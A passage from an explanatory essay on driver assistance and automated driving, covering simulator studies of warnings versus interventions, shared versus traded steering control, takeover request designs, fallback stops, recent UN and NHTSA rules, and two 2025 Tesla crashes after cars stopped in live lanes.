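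This argument is sound for the few seconds of braking, but a driver could also rely on the system in the minutes beforehand. Someone who reads messages a little more often because the car will probably brake benefits from every glance, even if the brakes never come on. Pointing out that this would be irrational doesn't settle whether many drivers do it, which is an empirical question.

### What drivers did in the simulator

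*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warning, action and no help in a moving-base driving simulator. Both warning and action were effective in preventing accidents, but how well drivers accepted them depended on the situation. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006), an early report from the same series of experiments, gives detailed figures.

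Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove at about 80 km/h around a 6 km motorway loop. Every three seconds they heard a simple sum and had to answer it aloud, which simulated a driver with a reduced grasp of the traffic. From time to time a lane was closed ahead. If it was the driver's own lane, the driver had to move over while a faster car was in the blind spot. If it was the overtaking lane, a faster car cut in front of the driver and then braked sharply. The warning was an audible message. The action was hard protection in the lane change and automatic braking when the other car cut in. Each driver met each situation twice under each condition, with these numbers of collisions:

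| Situation | No help | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change with a faster car in the blind spot | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With only ten drivers, the differences between warning and action are too small to show which works better. In the lane change, the improvement over driving without help is much larger, but everyone drove without help first, so practice may explain some of it. Half the drivers then had the warning before the action and the other half had the action first, which makes the comparison between those two fairer.

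The three collisions under hard protection are hard to reconcile with the model. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, the experiments assumed a computer that made no errors, so hard protection should have prevented every crash. Inagaki and Itoh don't explain these collisions. The system stepped in only once the driver had begun to steer, which may sometimes have been too late. If so, the formulas for support by action need another factor, the probability that the action works in the time and space available. Automatic braking needs this factor too, because no car can stop instantly. The 93% in the worked example is then an upper limit.

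The drivers also rated each kind of support on a ten-point scale. When another car cut in, their ratings of the warning and automatic braking did not differ significantly. For the lane change, they rated the warning and hard protection about equally effective but hard protection significantly less acceptable (p = 0.018, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was preferable for the lane change and that automatic braking was preferable when another car cut in.

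*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared warnings with soft protection. Itoh gives the collision counts for four traffic situations with ten trials each. These add up to 18 collisions in 40 trials without help, 4 with a warning and 2 with soft protection.

The two kinds of support failed in different situations. All four collisions after a warning happened in one situation, where every driver crashed without help and none did with soft protection. Both collisions with soft protection happened where there was a second car, further back and visible in the mirror. Itoh suggests that the driver thought the wheel had stiffened because of the visible car, when the cause was a nearer one in the blind spot. Presumably the driver judged the visible car to be far enough away and kept turning the wheel despite the resistance.

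The driver felt a signal, looked for its cause, found one and made a reasonable judgement about it. A driver may dismiss a correct warning for much the same reason. Itoh concludes that the car should tell the driver which vehicle it is reacting to, and mentions an experimental side mirror that turned automatically to show the hidden car and helped drivers notice it.

### Why drivers accepted one intervention and not the other

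Inagaki and Sheridan cautiously conclude from the ratings that people may accept a machine that takes over to do what they have failed or are unable to do, but may be reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. In a 2008 paper, Inagaki treats these as two separate kinds of authority, and finds no serious concerns about the first but acknowledges that the second may be controversial.

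This is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out the possibility that drivers disliked being puzzled more than being blocked. Inagaki and colleagues concluded in 2007 that drivers accepted interventions as long as no "automation surprises" could occur, meaning that the car did nothing they couldn't make sense of. Drivers could see why their car was braking when the other car cut in, but when they tried to change lanes, the danger was in the blind spot, so the car appeared to refuse their steering for no reason. In *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) report that drivers in their preliminary experiments did not always appreciate interventions whose intent they didn't understand.

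The two explanations call for different remedies. If drivers resent being blocked, they need a way to override the car, which is partly why Inagaki and Sheridan recommend soft protection. They suggest that an override might also help when the car brakes without good reason. A clear explanation at the right moment might be enough if drivers resent being puzzled, even with hard protection. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by blocking a lane change when the driver can clearly see the approaching car, or by braking for a danger the driver cannot see.

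### Protection that the driver may not notice

In the lane-change case, the computer can make one more kind of error: a faster car really is approaching in the next lane, but the computer wrongly infers that the driver wants to move there. The probability of needless support is then P("A"|NA) × P("U"|U), which is again the same for a warning, soft protection and hard protection.

A warning against a lane change annoys a driver who never intended one. That driver may not notice protection without an alert, because they can feel it only by turning the wheel, which Inagaki and Sheridan assume a driver who is staying in lane won't do. If the car sounds an alert whenever it applies the protection, the alert will annoy the driver as the warning did.

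That assumption is a little too strong. Drivers turn the wheel slightly all the time to stay in their lane, and more on a bend, so they might well notice a stiff wheel. A system that ignored their steering without telling them could alarm them on a curve unless it also followed the lane for them.

Inagaki and Itoh give a better example of harmless silence. A driver who wants to overtake keeps checking the side mirror for a gap, and the computer infers that the driver is paying too little attention to the car ahead. It prepares the emergency brakes without telling the driver. If the car ahead doesn't slow down, the computer returns the brakes to normal and the driver never finds out. If the car ahead brakes hard, the computer immediately brakes and warns the driver at the same time. Inagaki and Itoh put the silent preparation at step 8 of the scale of automation, where the computer informs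 the human only if asked, and the braking at step 6.5. They justify the silence by arguing that preparing the brakes cannot surprise anyone and that a car that reported everything would be annoying.

Preparing the brakes does not change how the car responds to the driver, but stiffening the wheel does. The computer stiffens the wheel because it predicts that the driver will steer, so the driver is likely to miss the change only if that prediction is wrong. If it is right, the driver turns the wheel and meets unexplained resistance, possibly while trying to avoid a tanker. The car could instead delay the alert until the driver begins to turn towards the next lane. Drivers who stayed in their lane would hear nothing, and those who steered would learn why the wheel was stiff, though later than with an ordinary warning.

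## The view that driver and car should steer together

Soft protection briefly stiffens the steering wheel when the computer predicts a dangerous lane change. Some engineers would instead have the car push gently on the wheel for the whole journey, so that driver and car steer together. They think warning the driver or taking over is a false choice, because the driver and the car can both act on the controls at once.

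Sheridan and Verplank distinguished shared control from traded control in their 1978 report, which also contains the ten-level scale. Human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they take turns. Driver and car trade control in emergency braking, and also when the car drives itself until it issues a takeover request.

### From a steering angle to a push on the hands

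The usual way to share steering is haptic (touch-based) shared control. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes the car's part as two calculations. The car first uses its sensor data to calculate a path and the steering angle needed to follow it. It then uses the difference between that angle and the wheel's actual angle to calculate a torque, or twisting force, which a motor applies to the steering.

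The driver feels this torque and can stay relaxed, push with it or tense their arms against it. The driver's torque and the car's add up to turn the steering wheel, and the front wheels follow it as they would in any car. The car measures the new angle and recalculates many times a second.

The simplest torque law is

T = K × (θ_car − θ)

where T is the motor's torque, θ_car the angle the car has computed, θ the actual angle, and K the gain, which sets how hard the motor pushes for a given gap. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, used this law with gains of 5.96 and 18.46 newton metres per radian (a radian is about 57 degrees). Suppose the car computes an angle of 30 degrees to the left and the driver wants to go straight on. Holding the wheel straight takes 3.1 newton metres at the low gain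 and 9.7 at the high one. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is like holding up 1.7 kg or 5.2 kg at the rim. For some steering systems, regulators limit how much force an override may need.

Drivers rarely hold the wheel rigidly, so it usually settles somewhere in between. If the driver's arms act like a spring of stiffness D pulling towards the driver's preferred angle, and the wheel's own tendency to centre itself is small enough to ignore, it comes to rest at

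θ = (K × θ_car + D × θ_driver) / (K + D)

If D is 6, an invented value, the example wheel settles at 15 degrees with the low gain and 23 degrees with the high one. To bring it back to 15 degrees against the high gain, the driver would have to tense up until D was about 18. With a gain of zero the driver steers alone, and a gain too high for anyone to overpower amounts to automatic steering. Abbink and colleagues call the gain setting the level of haptic authority. They found that researchers mostly seemed to choose it by trial and error.

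### Alert, intervention and override in one force

The car applies torque to the steering wheel without waiting for the driver's consent. The same push that starts the correction also alerts the driver to a disagreement and shows which way the computer would steer. The driver can override it by pushing back harder, without finding a button, and the system stays on afterwards.

The push is a limited alert, though, because it disappears when the two angles agree, and a driver with a light grip may not feel a small one. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, point out that drivers therefore can't always tell by feel whether the system is on. A driver also can't tell from a push to the left what caused it. This probably explains the collisions with soft protection in which, according to Itoh, the driver attributed the stiff wheel to the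 wrong car.

Abbink and colleagues proposed haptic sharing to meet four guidelines drawn from earlier work by Billings and others. The human should always remain in control, but be able to experience or start smooth shifts in authority. The human should get continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits are, and should interact with it continuously. Finally, the human should perform better or work less hard as a result. The driver remains in control only if designers keep the motor weaker than the driver. The driver then has Billings's easy override, but uses it by overpowering the motor instead of pressing a switch.

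### The rider and the horse

Flemisch and colleagues compared this arrangement in 2003 with riding a horse. A rider on a loose rein lets the horse choose its path and feels its movements through the reins. A rider who wants a particular path shortens the reins to enforce it. The horse stays involved in both cases, and control shifts between rider and horse without an alarm.

Abbink and colleagues describe a flight simulator with two settings based on the comparison. On the loose rein, the control stick was stiff around the computer's target position, so the computer did most of the flying. On the tight rein, the stick was softer and the pilot did most of it. If the pilot kept up a firm input on the loose rein, the system switched to the tight one. The pilot's effort therefore overrode the computer and also lowered its authority afterward, which the simple torque law does not do.

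De Winter objects that the comparison with horse riding doesn't tell engineers how to build anything, and that riding is difficult and dangerous. The difficulty seems the more serious objection, because a rider learns one horse over months, whereas someone who picks up a hire car at an airport has to know how to steer with it by the first bend.

### The debate over sharing and trading

De Winter and Abbink argued about sharing and trading control in front of their students for about ten years before publishing the debate, with Petermeijer as mediator. They agree that automation can cause the loss of skill and awareness that Bainbridge described. They also agree that drivers may take more risks, rely on the system too much, or find it annoying and switch it off.

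Abbink blames these problems on trading control and thinks sharing it would reduce them, because drivers who feel the automation all the time learn its limits and stay involved. The best-known evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been letting the automation drive left the road. Sharing control requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and give up other activities. Abbink accepts this, since drivers responsible for the car shouldn't be doing other things anyway.

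De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that shared steering does little for drivers the rest of the time. In a 2017 experiment by Melman and colleagues on a narrow road, drivers strayed 7.4 cm from the lane centre on average with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. On a wider road, Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) measured 14 to 16 cm with two kinds of shared steering and 23 cm without. Automatic steering can keep a car centred in its lane more accurately than people do, so de Winter sees no reason to involve a person in that task. Melman's drivers also drove faster with shared steering, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, although the increase disappeared when the system's torque faded above a set speed.

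When driver and car share the steering, they can work against each other. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which lane guidance improved lane-following by at least 30%. But when objects stood in the guided path, drivers hit more of them than when steering unaided. One remedy is to change the force the car applies to the wheel. In a system that Della Penna and colleagues tested in 2010, the wheel became easier to turn away from an obstacle straight ahead, and in the most urgent cases it pushed away from the straight-ahead position. The driver chose left or right, and the car then helped to complete the turn. With this support, drivers had fewer crashes and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

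Nobody knows much about what happens when the support stops after months of use. De Winter cites research suggesting that physical guidance doesn't help people learn movements and may hinder them. Moving between a guided wheel and an ordinary one might even erode skill more than trading control does. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that few experiments had studied overreliance or the retention of skills, so neither side can support its prediction with long-term data. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which uses a shared wheel to teach advanced driving, ends the training by giving the driver full control of the steering, but a commuter's lane-keeping system has no such final stage.

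### What happens in an emergency

Bhardwaj and colleagues put 48 drivers in a simulator at a constant 60 km/h. A pedestrian, deer or vehicle would enter the lane about one second ahead, and the car would steer round it. One group had a wheel disconnected from the road wheels, so their steering had no effect. The other two groups shared control with the car, at the high or the low gain. On the last drive, without warning, the car either ignored an obstacle or swerved into oncoming traffic when the lane was clear. These are the numbers of collisions:

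| Steering | Car steers correctly | Car fails to act | Car swerves for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Shared, high gain | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Shared, low gain | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The differences when the car failed to act could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are clearer. Startled drivers tend to fight the wheel, which is harmful when the car is steering correctly and useful when it is not. A higher gain reduces both the harm and the benefit. Drivers with the high gain said they recognised the false swerve but found it hard to overpower the motor in time.

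De Winter uses these results to argue for trading control. If the car steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and swerves wrongly in 1%, 1,000 emergencies produce 10 collisions with the driver disconnected, 55 with high-gain sharing and 228 with low-gain sharing. Even if the car were wrong a quarter of the time, disconnecting the driver would lead to slightly fewer collisions.

This calculation treats false swerves as a share of emergencies. In the experiment, though, they happened on a clear road, where cars spend nearly all their time, so it makes more sense to count them per genuine emergency. At the experiment's collision rates, disconnecting the driver loses its advantage once there is a little more than one false swerve for every three genuine emergencies. Only a very poor system would reach this ratio if most of its decisions concerned real obstacles, but a system that checks the road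 thousands of times for each obstacle could reach it even if it rarely made an error. The threshold is rough, because only eight drivers in each group experienced the false swerve.

Abbink excludes emergency braking and emergency steering from the argument because they act when the driver no longer can, and shared control is meant for tasks that either the driver or the car could do. De Winter says this sets the counterexample aside. The distinction is reasonable, but by making it Abbink concedes that shared control is not the answer when less than a second remains.

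Petermeijer proposes that the choice between trading and sharing control should depend on how complicated the surroundings are. Trading works on a motorway, where a capable car can predict its limits and request a takeover early. Sharing suits busier surroundings, where the car can't predict how much time a driver will have, because a driver who is already steering can correct it at once. Petermeijer also mentions a test-track comparison in which the car passed too close to a parked vehicle. Drivers preferred sharing control even though they had to push against the motor, whereas with traded control they switched the automation off by taking over.

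George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded control in a simulator with 24 drivers. The car overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h and, once on every automated drive, steered towards a motorcyclist without an alert. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and had more time to spare before a collision. The amount of conflict on the wheel did not differ detectably, which counts against the idea that sharing is inherently smoother. The comparison somewhat favoured sharing, because the trading system had no takeover request or warning sound. Drivers knew that the car might fail, so the study can't show whether sharing keeps a bored driver alert.

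### Changing the car's share as the driver changes

A fixed gain is too high at some moments and too low at others, so many designers now vary it. *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* describes a design in which the gain depends on how soon the car would cross the lane marking. More recent designs also take the driver into account.

*Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) divides control of the steering according to whether the driver and the computer agree. The computer multiplies the driver's steering input by its own and adds up the result over a short period. If the total is positive, both have been steering the same way and the car takes a larger share to relieve the driver; if it is negative, they disagree and the driver gets the dominant share. *RDAS*, a strategy for takeovers, instead predicts how a capable driver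 would steer, treats departures from that prediction as a sign of reduced ability, and sets the driver's share accordingly.

These rules can conflict. A driver who swerves away from the computer's path gains authority under the agreement rule but may lose it under the ability rule. The agreement rule is better if the driver has seen a tanker braking ahead, and the ability rule is better if the driver is falling asleep. The wheel angle alone may not distinguish these cases, so the car needs other evidence about the driver.

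*Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* gets that evidence from driver monitoring. In this 2026 real-car test, the monitoring system switched between ordinary power steering, shared control and full automation, and vibrations or forces signalled the change to the driver. The system reduced the risk of leaving the lane and made drivers more attentive in the two situations tested. Under full automation, however, the driver and car no longer share control, so this design combines both sides of the Delft debate.

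Sharing control gradually could also make a takeover less abrupt. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) gives the driver's goals a weight that can rise while the car's falls, and the driver can feel the car's remaining input through the wheel. A car might decide how quickly to hand over control using a model like the one in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That model estimates how poorly a driver is judging distances, how strongly the driver reacts to approaching objects and how late the driver acts, and updates these estimates from the driver's steering and pedal use. In tests with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the dangerous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that did not adapt. It predicts when help is needed but does not change the car's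 share of control.

### Hands off the wheel, or no column behind it

A driver who has let go of the wheel can't feel the car's push or correct it. The car then steers alone, using a motor its designers deliberately kept weak. In a 2012 experiment by Mulder and colleagues, a car with shared steering stayed on the road when drivers released the wheel, but it kept its lane less well than when they held it. Making the steering force stronger would help a driver who has fainted, but it would make the system harder for everyone else to override unless the car could detect that a driver had fainted. The car might even register an unconscious driver's weight against the wheel as deliberate resistance.

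Holding the wheel doesn't guarantee attention either. Petermeijer warns that after long use, drivers could keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention. Some cars with shared steering already need status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings, the separate alerts that sharing was supposed to make less necessary.

The form of haptic shared control that Abbink defends also relies on a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. In a steer-by-wire car, electronics replace the steering column. A motor can imitate the feel of sharing, and software can make the front wheels follow the driver's hands, but drivers can no longer tell from the feel whether they have any authority. Bhardwaj's disconnected drivers felt the same motor gain as the low-gain group, but their steering did not change the car's path.

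## The view that the driver should not be the backup

Shared steering helps only while somebody is holding the wheel. The fourth view is that a self-driving car shouldn't need anybody to hold it, even when something breaks. The car must handle its own faults by switching to a backup part, slowing down or stopping somewhere safe. It may still tell the people inside what has happened, but their safety doesn't depend on hearing it.

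Level 4 cars, by definition, do not need the driver as a backup. The dispute is about Level 3 and the more capable assistance systems. Critics think both rely on drivers when they are badly prepared to help.

### A request that may go unanswered

Control can pass from driver to car or from car to driver, and either can make that decision. Of these four combinations, Inagaki (2015), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving*, singles out the car deciding to hand control to the driver as a serious safety problem. Suppose a lane-keeping system detects that the driver has almost stopped steering and announces that it will switch itself off so that the driver has to steer. If the driver is drowsy and misses the message, neither the driver nor the system will be steering.

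Even professionals can fail at this kind of handover. In the 2018 lecture, 稲垣 gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected at high altitude because the airspeed readings were inconsistent, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft and lost control.

The lecture also sets out a critique of Level 3 that 稲垣 developed with Sheridan. Under SAE's 2016 definition, the car asks the driver to take over and switches itself off an appropriate time later. The critique asks what happens if the driver doesn't respond, and compares four designs:

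- **Immediate handover:** The car tells the driver to take over at once and switches itself off.
- **Timed request:** The car gives the driver a fixed time, then switches itself off whether or not the driver has taken over.
- **Request with a veto:** The car gives the same fixed time, but a driver who can't or won't take over may refuse, and the car then brings itself to a safer state. If the driver doesn't answer at all, the car switches itself off.
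- **Confirmed handover:** The car switches itself off only when it has confirmed that the driver is driving. If that doesn't happen in time, it brings itself to a safer state.

Let r be the probability that the driver takes over in time and v the probability that the driver uses the veto. Let a be the benefit of a successful takeover, b the benefit of the car's own fallback, and c the cost of having nobody in control. The expected values are then:

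timed request = r × a − (1 − r) × c

request with a veto = r × a + v × b − (1 − r − v) × c

confirmed handover = r × a + (1 − r) × b

In an invented example, a is 10, b is 6, c is 100, 90% of drivers take over and 5% use the veto. The timed request is then worth −1, the request with a veto 4.3 and the confirmed handover 9.6. Immediate handover ranks below all three, because fewer drivers respond in time and those who do may drive badly.

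The order of the other three depends on little more than the assumption that it is better for a car to stop itself than for nobody to control it. That assumption is hard to deny, so the order looks almost trivial, but it is awkward for SAE because SAE's definition describes the timed request.

The comparison also assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to all three requests. Drivers who learn that the car will cope without them might well stop responding. With these numbers, a confirmed handover would still be worth 6 if every driver ignored it, so this wouldn't matter unless the car's own fallback were dangerous.

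SAE's 2016 levels have no place for the confirmed handover. It isn't Level 3, because the car provides the fallback, and it isn't Level 4, because the driver is still expected to respond. SAE's 2014 version had a level that fitted, called High Automation. 稲垣 recommends either restoring it between Levels 3 and 4 or redefining Level 3 to include a fallback by the car. In the lecture, 稲垣 also asks what Level 3 is for, since people who must be ready to drive at any moment can hardly relax or concentrate on work.

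Inagaki's 2015 article suggests that the car should slow down gently as soon as it detects that the driver will need to take over. Suppose a car at 120 km/h detects a problem ten seconds ahead. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, it reaches the problem after about 12 seconds, travelling at 76 km/h. If it slows at twice that rate, it stops about 55 metres short of the problem, and nobody has to take over unless the stop itself creates a danger.

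According to the lecture, slowing down improves the confirmed handover only if the driver would handle the situation better than the car. If the car would handle it better, slowing down does harm, because a calmer driver is more likely to take over.

### Supervisors with a split second

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, makes a similar objection to assistance systems. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed new rules for these systems. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that the rules let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The car checks that they are looking ahead.

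ETSC argues that people pay less attention as these systems get better, and that a camera can't tell whether somebody looking at the road is thinking about it. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have drivers monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second when it fails. The driver is still legally responsible for everything the car does.

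A Level 3 driver gets a request to take over and, under the UN rules on automated lane keeping, has about ten seconds to respond. A driver supervising an assistance system may get neither the request nor the time, because the system doesn't have to recognise every situation it can't handle. So the objection to using the driver as the backup is, if anything, stronger for assistance systems.

It doesn't follow that the car should be its own backup, since one could equally make drivers keep their hands on the wheel, as Abbink would. ETSC itself asks only for an EU road safety agency to investigate crashes involving these systems and for action against misleading product names.

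### How a car brings itself to a stop

If the driver isn't the backup, the car needs something to do when it can't continue. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre. Designs differ, but it usually goes like this:

1. **Detect the fault.** The car compares its sensors and computers with one another and works out what has failed and what still works.
2. **Decide whether to ask for help.** If somebody on board is supposed to take over and there is time, the car issues a takeover request and keeps driving. If the fault is too severe to wait, or nobody responds, it starts the manoeuvre.
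3. **Choose where to stop.** The options are its own lane, the hard shoulder, or somewhere further on, such as an exit or a lay-by.
4. **Signal.** The car switches on its hazard lights, or its indicators if it has to change lanes first.
5. **Slow down and stop.** The car keeps steering throughout, since a car that merely brakes may drift out of its lane.
6. **Secure the car.** It applies the parking brake, leaves the hazard lights on and, in some designs, calls for help.

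Choosing where to stop is the hardest part, because the fault may rule out the better options. To reach the shoulder from the middle lane, the car must detect traffic beside and behind it. A car that has lost its rear and side sensors may have to stop in its lane, even if the shoulder is empty. A spare set of forward sensors would be enough to stop in lane, but a car that can reach the shoulder after any single failure needs a duplicate of nearly everything.

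Stopping in the lane is quick. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a May 2026 amendment to the global rules that gives a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in connection with the fallback. At that rate, a car doing 120 km/h stops in about eight seconds and 139 metres. But the stopped car is an obstacle, and the risk continues until somebody moves it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stationary car has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being hit each minute and that help takes 20 minutes to arrive. The total risk is about 1%. If there is an exit 2 km ahead, driving to it is safer unless the damaged car has more than a 1 in 200 chance of crashing per kilometre. A car that has lost one of several cameras is probably well below that threshold, while one with failing brakes may exceed it. The right choice also depends on the traffic, since stopping is much less dangerous in a queue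 than on a fast road at night.

Someone other than the driver could help to move the car. Inagaki proposes a control centre that supervises automated cars and drives them remotely when necessary. A remote operator faces the same problem as an inattentive driver if the car is moving at 120 km/h, but has more time to understand the situation once the car has stopped.

### What the UN adopted in June 2026

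In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes countries without this system, such as the United States.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called that regulation a draft and gave governments six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

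*The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two types of feature in the rules. An ADSF-1 feature requires a "fallback user" who resumes control on request, and an ADSF-2 feature is designed to work without one. An ADSF-1 feature must verify that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If there is no fallback user, or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

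This is close to the confirmed handover that Inagaki and Sheridan ranked first. The car can still ask the driver to take over first, but if the driver doesn't respond, the car is no longer left with nobody in control. The rules are slightly stricter than the proposal in one respect. They require the car to check that the driver is ready to drive, because a driver can start steering without being ready.

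The drafters were still replacing the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" in spring 2026, when an amendment that GlobalAutoRegs lists changed it to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the annexes. "Mitigated" claims less than "minimal" and seems more accurate, since a car that stops in a motorway lane has reduced one risk and created another.

The rules set few pass-or-fail tests for any of this. In March 2026 the co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring of cars in use than on such tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This approach suits a manoeuvre whose best form varies with the fault and the road, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of manufacturers and approval authorities.

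The drafters had not settled how the fallback should differ between the two types of feature. In April 2026 they postponed explaining the differences until the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to any suggestion that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard, and proposed requiring both types to aim to stop in a safe place and within the traffic rules.

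### When the person on board wants control back

If a car that doesn't need the driver still has a steering wheel and pedals, it has to respond when a person uses them. The occupant may want to drive or have leaned on the wheel while asleep. GlobalAutoRegs lists two Chinese proposals on this subject from June 2025, one on the state of the controls and the other on suppressing them.

Disabling the driver's controls would prevent accidental inputs but would also remove the quickest override. The case for doing so is strongest where the car can deal with every fault itself. It is weakest where the driver may have to take over a minute later, because someone who has just found that the steering wheel does nothing may not immediately realise that it works again.

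In December 2025 Germany and the UK proposed allowing an automated driving system to fall back to assisted driving, in which the car keeps steering but the person must supervise it. This partial handover is less abrupt than returning the whole task at once, but it turns a passenger into a supervisor, a role ETSC thinks people perform badly. The car may also feel exactly the same from the driver's seat before and after the change, and if the person isn't watching, the car has no backup.

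Discussion about switching the system off continued after the rules were adopted. On 1 October 2026 GlobalAutoRegs listed a proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC on what should happen when the user asks to deactivate the system. An ADSF-2 feature would start a handover only if it could assess the user as available to take control. If the user still wasn't properly engaged when the handover time ran out, the car could cancel the handover and keep driving instead of stopping. It would have to tell the user promptly that it had cancelled the handover, and why.

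Under this proposal, the user's wish to drive is not enough to override the car. Whether the user or the car requests the handover, whichever is driving keeps control until the other has taken over. This protects somebody who presses the button by mistake or has just woken up. It disadvantages a competent driver whom the car wrongly judges to be unavailable, and Billings would presumably have objected that such a driver is no longer in command. The requirement to give a reason helps because a driver who knows what the car is waiting for may be able to provide it.

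### A car without a brake pedal

On 26 June 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed that vehicles designed to be driven only by an automated system should no longer need a hand- or foot-operated brake, the most familiar driver override. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* states that automated cars with manual controls would have to keep theirs. Every vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance.

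One argument for the change is that carmakers must currently pay to fit a part that nobody is supposed to use. Another is safety. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that a passenger could press a brake pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated system. If a child stamped on the pedal while the car was travelling at 100 km/h, the car behind could crash.

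The brake warning light, which currently has to be in the driver's view, would instead have to be visible from every seat. NHTSA asked whether app notifications or other alerts inside the car might work better. These alerts would not require anyone to act at the controls, but they might help a passenger decide whether to get out at the next stop.

The changes listed by Crowell & Moring don't include a requirement for a button that lets passengers ask the car to stop. Such a button would avoid much of the problem with the pedal. Passengers who felt ill, saw smoke or no longer trusted the car could end the journey without having to judge the traffic, because the car would choose when and where to stop. The button would be little use if the car failed to detect a person in front of it, because the car would find a good place to stop too late. In that case, only a pedal or an emergency switch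 would help, and only if somebody was watching.

The proposal was not yet a rule during the public comment period. Comments were first due by 27 July, and NHTSA later extended the deadline by 30 days.

### When the stop is the danger

The main objection to this view is that a car's own fallback may put people in danger. The fallback had a value of 6 in the comparison of handovers, but the value might be −20 if the car can only stop in a fast lane at night. In that case, if 90% of drivers would respond to the timed request, the confirmed handover remains better only if at least 63% of drivers take over when it is used. It is then no longer safe to assume that drivers who become complacent do no harm.

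A car that stops on a highway can be hit by other vehicles, as happened in two fatal crashes in October 2025. On 6 October, at about 9.25 in the evening, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry swerved to avoid it but clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. The police said they did not know why the car had stopped. On 31 October, just after three in the morning, a pickup hit the back of another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, killing its driver.

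Early news coverage of the crashes did not mention driver assistance. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, made the connection in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using* and a follow-up, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026). The site matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA by comparing details such as the place, model and time. In both reports, Tesla marked its assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph.

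*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. The public therefore can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving, or why they stopped. Tesla did not answer a request for comment before Gizmodo published *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*.

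Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem with Tesla's systems, or that the driver had a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* adds that either driver might have fallen asleep and the system then stopped the car. If the cars braked for nothing, they should not have stopped at all, whereas if the drivers were asleep or ill, stopping may have been reasonable, but the cars should not have stopped in the lane.

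Both cars had driver assistance systems, so neither crash shows how the fallback required by the new UN rules would perform. Two crashes also can't show how often a stop in a live lane leads to a crash, because stops that end safely rarely make the news. To estimate that, regulators would need reports of dangerous stops that did not lead to a crash.

The UN rules may not provide them. They require manufacturers to report when a car fails to reach a required mitigated risk condition. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out in April that the text did not require a report when a car reached that condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place to stop. On that reading, a manufacturer might not have to report a car that stopped in the middle lane of a busy motorway.

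## Is there enough time to hand over to the driver?

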